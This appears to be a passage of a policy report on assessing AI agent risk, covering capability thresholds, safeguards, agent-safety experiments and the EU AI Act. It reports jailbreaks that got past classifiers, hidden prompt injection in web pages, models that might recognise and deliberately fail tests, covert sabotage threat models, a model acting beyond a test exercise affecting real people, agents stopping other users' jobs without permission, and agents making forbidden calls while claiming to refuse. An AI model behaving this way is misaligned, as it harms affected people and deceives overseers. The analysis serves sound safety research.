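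In the first week of August, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra and saw significant advances in coding and hacking. After consulting experts, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day, while testing was still under way. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do everything in the definition, but it acted as though the model might. This is a sensible way to use a threshold when underestimating a model could do much more harm than overestimating it. The decision therefore depended on expert judgement as well as on a score.

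OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, isolated its test environments and tightened security around its weights. It also began using automated monitors to check Astra's chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts) in every agentic use, including training, so that security staff could interrupt anything dangerous. Although OpenAI had tested the model itself, almost all of these measures changed its deployment context, which was internal to OpenAI because the model had no customers yet.

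The announcement set no condition for releasing Astra. Anthropic's published comparisons from November include scores for GPT-6 Astra, so the finding seems not to have delayed the model's release for long. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's second version, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance. SORA would give little credit to a safeguard without a stated level of assurance, however effective its designer believed it to be.

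### Measuring ability in hours

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold would be easier with a good scale of ability. The best-known candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which tends to fall as the tasks get longer:

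P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β is how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so it is difficult to find tasks that are still hard enough.

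The 27 hours is the time a person would take, not the time a model can work unsupervised, and the model may finish much sooner. The model is also expected to succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, which is a poor standard for most jobs. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6 hours 45 minutes, and 99% of tasks that take 16 minutes. The company with the payment agent should care more about the 99% figure, and more still about what happens in the remaining 1%. Time horizons show how fast ability is growing, but they do not measure how much damage a failure could do.

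### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a baseline year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

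In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In Anthropic's illustration, that factor would give a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, and nobody can measure that difference reliably. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

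In the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document of test results that accompanied the model, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold. The card was dated 9 November. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, on the basis of "what we expect from future models", and that it was still evaluating the implications. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a model and the second is about the company's rate of progress. Forecasting has an advantage over testing, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to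 avoid helping other developers.

### One model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, mainly because of its hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from limiting access to a handful of organisations to selling a public version in less than three months. The public version, Claude Fable 5, was more capable than anything Anthropic had released before, but the company was willing to sell it because it had built new safeguards.

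Anthropic has repeated this arrangement with each update. The 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and organisations must apply to use it.

When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to configure this fallback themselves. By default, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. These measures reduce the model's usefulness to ordinary users very little. On a benchmark of scientific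 research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

To get Mythos, security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biomedical researchers through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic (2026) had proposed this kind of vetting in October 2024, before the Mythos models existed. It planned to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, and called the vetting a "compensating control" for weaker safeguards. Aviation authorities may similarly allow a riskier flight if the operator has provided stronger evidence of safety.

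The cyber tests do not distinguish between the two products, because they measure what the model can do with as little interference from its safeguards as possible. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattack scenarios, and its predecessor scored 61.7%. The decision that followed covered who may use the model, for which subjects, and under what monitoring, but it leaves out much of the rest of the deployment context. For example, the summariser and the payment agent could both run on Fable 5.2 with identical safeguards. A filter for hacking and biology is unlikely to stop a faulty billing change, because the change looks like ordinary programming.

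### How well the safeguards hold

Fable's filters matter a great deal because the underlying models do not always refuse malicious requests. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, has cyber skills at least equal to those of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, and the *Claude Opus 5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

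When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it judged in its *System Card* (2026) that the model's cyber safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Within weeks, somebody found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) serious enough to prompt US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a separate AI model that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said this classifier blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

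Stopping 99% of attempts is not complete protection, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring helps because it gives Anthropic a chance to notice the failed attempts and block the account. The 99% figure is also weak evidence about the next technique, because it applies to one that Anthropic already knew about.

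Later evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1, the direct predecessor of the November model. It has also built an automated system that searches for jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic compared this system with its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for breaking the safeguards, and judged in October that it had reached its goal of matching or beating all the participants combined. The comparison covered the filters for biological weapons, so it is stronger evidence for the biology safeguards than for the cyber ones.

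Most of this evidence comes from the company that sells the model. In SORA, high assurance requires a competent third party to verify a safeguard, but outside access to Anthropic's models has been uneven. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes the first time the UK's AI Security Institute was left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. By the end of November, Anthropic had given METR and two other organisations what it calls "employee-like access".

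Safeguards can also fall behind the models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the next model's release by six weeks and limited its use by staff. Amodei wrote that the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, and that the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek, instead describes the six weeks as a delay to training. In both accounts, Anthropic accepted a commercial cost because its safeguards were not ready, although no rule required it to.

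### Low risk because of limited ability

Filters against misuse do little about a model that causes harm on its own initiative. For that threat, Anthropic relies on an argument with eight main claims, set out in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Anthropic then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. In the worst case, where a model was misaligned in every setting and nobody knew, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

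METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

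A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which part of the argument does the work. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, a 1% chance that such a model could carry out serious sabotage, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The chance of disaster is

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00025

or one in 4,000. Now suppose a later model is almost certainly able to carry out the sabotage, so the 1% becomes 90%. If nothing else changes, the chance of disaster is about one in 44. Poor safeguards and uncertain alignment hardly mattered while the model was incapable, and now they decide the outcome.

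A system's limited ability is a good reason to consider it safe, and often the best available, but that limit may not last. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 3.2 from one Risk Report to the next. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own report, that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow. Inability also becomes harder to demonstrate as models improve, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

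Under the industry recommendations in Anthropic's policy, a developer's first safety case for misaligned AI may "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds of evidence. They could restrict what models can access inside the company, review the code that models write, monitor their behaviour, and show that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Tests of whether a model could sabotage anything unnoticed would still count. The access restrictions, code review and monitoring all concern the model's deployment context. To replace the argument that a model is incapable of serious harm, Anthropic would need to show, much as SORA requires of a drone operator, that the system stays within its limits and that somebody notices when it does not, with good evidence for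 both claims.

METR doubts the monitoring in particular, so this case does not seem ready yet.

### What thresholds are good for

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a developer can apply it before a model is deployed. OpenAI restricted Astra before any customer had used it, whereas no one can assess the payment agent until a company has decided to build one. Testing the model also saves effort, because Anthropic can learn from one round of tests which subjects need filters in every job that customers give Fable 5.2. Capability thresholds are probably the right approach to the risk of a model helping with biological weapons, since it needs no special permissions to give such advice.

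Thresholds also make a company decide in advance what would worry it, but this is less useful if the company can interpret the results as it likes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic's threshold decisions are "a function of vibes" because the scores go up a little with each model and the company then decides whether the total is enough. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the R&D threshold. Anthropic has partly conceded the point, saying in February 2026 that ruling out an earlier version of that threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

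The thresholds are also set for catastrophes, which leaves much of the harm that agents do in ordinary jobs below them. A model far below every threshold can still delete a customer database if someone gives it the password. Experiments that hold the model fixed and change its setting show that tools and permissions can also change the result of a test.

The setting of a capability test can make the test itself dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. A score for the exercise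 would measure only whether the model retrieved the data. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests, which reduces what a model can reach without changing the model.

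## Experiments that keep the model and change its setting

Researchers can directly test whether a setting contributes to risk by running the same model in two setups and comparing what it does. If the risk came from the model alone, the results would be the same. Researchers first ran these experiments on single agents, and later on teams of agents and on agents that work for different people.

### From a chat window to a browser

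*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a web agent that ran on the same model. Both were given the same ten harmful requests, three times each. GPT-4o alone refused all 30 times. The agent refused outright only 16 times and completed the harmful task 10 times, on mock-ups of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn.

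They then added parts of the agent to the plain model one at a time, to see where the refusals disappeared:

| Setup | Outright refusals out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 30 |
| Plus the request repeated in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | 28 |
| Plus choosing actions one step at a time | 22 |
| Plus seeing web pages and its own earlier actions (the full agent) | 16 |

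The effects of these parts depend on each other. When the request appeared only in the user's message, giving the model a list of actions to choose from made no difference. Chiang and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely covers harmful requests inside a system prompt, and that a model choosing one click at a time may fail to track what the clicks lead to. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. The drop from 30 to 28 is only two runs and could easily be chance. The drop from 30 to 16 is much harder to explain by chance, although the experiment covered only ten requests and one model.

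On real websites, the agent was more willing to misbehave than on mock-up sites but did less damage. It refused outright in only 3 of 30 runs, and in another 7 it refused at some point but acted anyway. It completed just one harmful task because it had more trouble operating real pages, a limitation that has lessened in later models. Testing on mock-up sites therefore overstated both how well the agent behaved and how effective it was.

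### What changed with newer models

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, ran seven models in six web-agent scaffolds, which they call harnesses, on 505 attack tasks. They counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could do a harmless version of the same task, so an agent got no credit for incompetence. Across the six scaffolds, attacks on three of the models succeeded this often:

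| Model | Malicious request from the user | Instructions hidden in a web page | Deceptive page design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 36% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 36% | 23% |

The two newer models mostly resisted a malicious user even when they ran as agents, so the 2025 result is probably out of date for the best models. But they were no better than GPT-4o at ignoring instructions hidden in a page. A developer who tested only how a model answers harmful requests would miss this problem.

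The choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model. The share of attacks resisted ranged from 58% to 80% across the six scaffolds, averaged over models, and from 58% to 77% across the seven models, averaged over scaffolds. GPT-4o resisted 84% of attacks in the Agent-E scaffold but 43% in Skyvern 2.0. Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model overall, but in Agent-E it resisted 75% of attacks, fewer than GPT-4o. A ranking of models by safety may therefore change with the scaffold.

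Some failures occurred without an attacker. Wu and colleagues also tested agents on pages with no malicious text, such as a course-selection form with an out-of-place field for a credit card number. Agents sometimes filled in the field, apparently because it looked like part of the task. In some scaffolds, these pages caused unsafe actions slightly more often than pages with an explicit attack.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared how five open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, behaved in plain chat and as agents. They wrote each harmful request in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools that could, for example, send a wire transfer or change a student's grade. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting.

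That range overstates the contrast a little, because it counts only changes for the worse. Command R 7B, the model at the bottom of the range, failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests in chat but made an unsafe call for only 11% of the requests, since it rarely used its tools. Gupta and colleagues also reworded the tool versions to name specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) helps separate the two effects. In three small models, an agent-style framing left refusal rates above 96%. Refusals fell when the models had tools, and fell further when the researchers directed the models to act.

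Instructions can also narrow the gap. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the system prompt, the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found a similar spread among six leading models of early 2026. Changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57 in the most affected. Even with safety reminders, there were 219 runs in which a model made the forbidden call and then told the user that it could not help, so a check of the final message alone would have counted these runs as refusals.

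Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocks forbidden calls. The models attempted just as many forbidden calls with the software as without it, but they leaked less personal information. This supports judging safeguards separately from the model, because the software reduced harm without making any model behave better.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general rule that agents are less safe. It scored 60,112 answers from six models, with and without scaffolds, to questions that tested bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the overall safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some of that drop may come from a changed question rather than worse behaviour, because this scaffold often left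 out the multiple-choice options when it passed the parts on. On the flattery questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with this scaffold, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

Gringras tested answers to questions, using scaffolds with no tools that could affect anything outside the test, so the small effects are consistent with the larger ones in the studies of tool use. Adding more software around a model does not seem to make it much less safe on average, but giving it ways to act and exposing it to text from strangers can.

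Testing a model alone can give a misleading score for an agent, and no fixed adjustment would correct it, because the error varies with the model, the scaffold, the instructions and the type of attack. Simulated tasks are enough to show that results don't carry over from one setup to another, but they are poor evidence of how often deployed agents cause harm. The company with the payment agent would learn more by testing the model inside its own scaffold, with the tools and instructions it plans to use.

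### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A company may also split a job among several agents. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found on 12 tasks that teams of agents served business goals better than a single agent, but behaved less ethically or safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for the cause, using five Claude models.

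In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%. The average cost would then be at least

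(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much of each to give up. In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. In a group with 28 sepsis patients, that is about 17 more people sent home untreated. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Neither the model's ability nor its result on one task predicted how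 a team would do on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which in people means that each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Across all five models the single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the team. Once the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account for

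(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84%

of the gap. For the news recommender the same calculation gives only 16%, which could be chance. The researchers also observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the 84% is not proof of cause.

The changes they made to the teams are stronger evidence, because they assigned those at random. The table shows how many points each one added to the safety score of the basic team, averaged over the five models:

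| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Manager writes a safety document first | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could edit any file in it. Having a safety lead closed the gap in the sepsis task but did almost nothing for the news recommender unless the team also had the document. Group chat was unreliable, adding 54 points in the sepsis task with Mythos Preview but taking away 3 with Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

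The coders' behaviour was often reasonable. Companies want an agent to stay within its assigned task, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' code unasked creates a different risk. But nobody in the basic team was responsible for checking the work as a whole. If the company replaced its payment agent with a manager and eight coders, the chance of an unnoticed fault could rise even if the model and permissions stayed the same. Assessors taking an operation-centric approach would catch this only if they asked which agent or person tests the finished change and has the authority to stop it.

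The two goals in each task conflict, so a "safer" team also spends more money or gets fewer page views. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the single agent's choice is the right balance. They studied only Claude models. In a third set of tasks, writing proposals for consulting clients, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 and smaller with most of the others. The experiments show that dividing up a job can make its result much less safe, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

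### One agent for each user

Unlike the agents in those teams, agents that belong to different people may have no common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve one user but draw on a shared resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models in each. For comparison, they had a single agent, the coordinator, serve all the users.

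In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight, and the budget is too small for everything they want. In the second, programmers' agents compete to get code changes tested and merged before a release. In the third, patients' agents book urgent appointments at a full clinic, where each booking displaces somebody else, who then needs a new appointment. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

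| Setting | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Code changes before a release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with each patient's details given in one call | 83% | 71% |
| Clinic, with the details spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

The agents in the right-hand column could send each other messages. In the computing task, teams that couldn't communicate did far worse, reaching 7%. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other. They still had shared patient notes and the calendar, which may have been enough.

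With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the number of users rose from 4 to 16. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a better total result, so scoring agents on the group's total could reward them for overriding the people who lost out.

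The fourth setting involved group bookings and shared food orders in which one user makes a particular request. In some scenarios the request matters for safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Timing appears to be the main cause. Somebody had sent the request to the agent that made the booking in 94–99% of completed bookings, but that agent had received it in time in only 47–67% of them.

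When researchers reran failed bookings and blocked each agent from confirming until it had read its messages, Opus 5 met the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% when they changed nothing. Letting only a lead agent confirm the booking made almost no difference, although a lead had helped a great deal with the computing budget. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents can therefore work well, but each setting needed a different fix.

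Paliskara and colleagues designed every scenario so that the users' wishes would conflict, which makes failures more likely than in a typical office. The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests. In practice it would need access to everyone's data, so its permissions would look worse in an assessment than those of any single user's agent. The claims about consent rely on a Claude model's judgement, which the researchers did not check against human opinion. The main scores are more reliable because they come directly from records of what the agents did.

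### When each agent is acceptable alone

Harm can build up across agents even when each one stays within its limits. Suppose the company approves twelve agents, each of which may use up to 10% of the payment system's capacity. If all twelve reach their limit at once, they demand 120% of capacity and customers' payments start to fail. Assessors could correctly judge each agent harmless on its own and still miss this, because the limit that matters is the payment system's total capacity. SORA has a similar gap for fleets of drones, which JARUS leaves to a separate assessment.

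The company could partly close the gap by assessing the payment system as well as the agents. It would set a total for all the agents, keep some capacity in reserve, and review earlier approvals whenever it added another agent. A lead did something similar for the shared computing budget, but this approach needs someone with authority over every agent, and there may be no such person when the agents belong to different companies. The booking check is more promising in that case because the platform that takes the bookings can enforce it no matter who owns the agents.

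The experiments support this second lesson less firmly than the first. They show that agents serving separate users can produce a bad result together, and the comparison with a coordinator makes it unlikely that the tasks were simply too hard. But most of the losses were unfinished jobs and missed preferences, in small groups that the researchers designed. A simulation with 16 users or a few dozen patients can't establish that thousands of separately approved agents will cause serious accidents.

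Testing combinations in advance is also expensive. The largest clinic scenarios had 52 agents, which makes 1,326 possible pairs, and some failures may appear only when many agents act at once. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They say most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments.

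## The EU AI Act's rules for models and for uses

The experiments suggest that regulators need to look at both a model and the job it does. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in August 2024, has separate rules for each. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

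According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the Act originally targeted only systems with a specific purpose, and lawmakers added the rules on models later, in response to ChatGPT. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Agents have no category of their own. An agent is typically a system that contains a general-purpose model, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, applies the rules for both models and systems to agents.

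### Rules that follow the model

A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Companies that provide such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

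Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. A model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In Article 51 of the Act, the European Union presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common approximation for language models is

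training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over. This calculation doesn't depend on how people later use the model.

A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model, for instance after an alert from its panel of 60 independent scientists. When deciding, the Commission may consider how many registered users the model has, how autonomous it is and whether it uses tools. These criteria bring in a little deployment context, but a designation covers the model in every use.

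Training compute is easy to calculate before release, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for model providers, assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations within a few years, and suggested raising it or adding measures of capability.

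The threshold can also miss models that are as capable as those it covers. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of AI progress, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model a year later with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Leaving out the later model may fit the Act's aim of covering the most advanced models, but if that model can help someone make a biological weapon, it is no less dangerous because a better one exists.

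The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies cover some of the same threats.

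### Rules that follow the use

An AI system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, with some exceptions for minor tasks. Examples in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, include software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

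The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, defined as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Intended purpose is much narrower than deployment context. If a company gives the summariser a folder of job applications and has it rank the candidates, the system becomes high-risk, even though it has no network connection and can only write text. The payment agent is probably not high-risk, however costly its mistakes could be, because editing billing code is not a listed use. The categories are based on dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, not on an agent's permissions.

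Safeguards don't change the category either. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Unlike SORA, which gives credit for well-proven safeguards, the Act bases the category on purpose alone, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter click "approve" on every ranking. But a carefully contained hiring agent also falls into the same category as a poorly contained one.

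Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft guidelines treat several agents as a single system when they feed information into one decision. A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work among agents. Assessing the whole system could catch failures like those Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams where no agent checked the finished program.

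### Who owes what when an agent is adapted for hiring

Suppose a developer trains a model with systemic risk and sells a general-purpose office agent built on it. Its instructions and advertising consistently exclude hiring. A software company then adapts the agent to shortlist job applicants and sells the result to employers. By changing the intended purpose to a high-risk one, the software company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Once all the rules apply, the main duties will be:

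| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight, register the system, write instructions |
| Employer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works |

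An employer that adapted the general agent itself would have the duties in both of the last two rows.

The software company needs information from the developer to do all of this. Model providers have less choice about sharing it under the Act than drone designers have under SORA, because the Act requires providers to give documentation to companies that build systems on their models. If a provider fails to do so, those companies can report it to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models. The documentation should help the software company understand the model, but the company would still have to test its own product for problems such as bias against older applicants.

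### Agents with no fixed purpose

Many agents are sold for almost any office task, so their intended purpose is unclear. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The whole system then counts as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not prevent this if the provider's examples or advertising promote that use.

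The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more of the responsibility on users, arguing that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT chooses its specific use and so defines its intended purpose. This fits awkwardly with the Act's definition, which refers to what the provider intends. The argument is stronger when the provider has clearly excluded hiring and an employer adapts the agent for it anyway. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

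If the final version keeps this approach, developers will have a strong reason to exclude hiring, credit and other listed uses from general-purpose agents. An exclusion marks where customers' own duties begin, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from giving the agent CVs to screen. Regulators may need to check these exclusions against how customers actually use the agent, just as they may need to check the boundaries that drone operators draw on their maps.

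### How much context the Code of Practice requires

Model providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk, and expressly not to AI systems. Even so, signatories agree that their risk assessments should cover the foreseeable system architecture, other software around the model, and the computing power available while it runs. They must also run lighter tests at set points during the model's life, which can include changes to its affordances or to who can access it.

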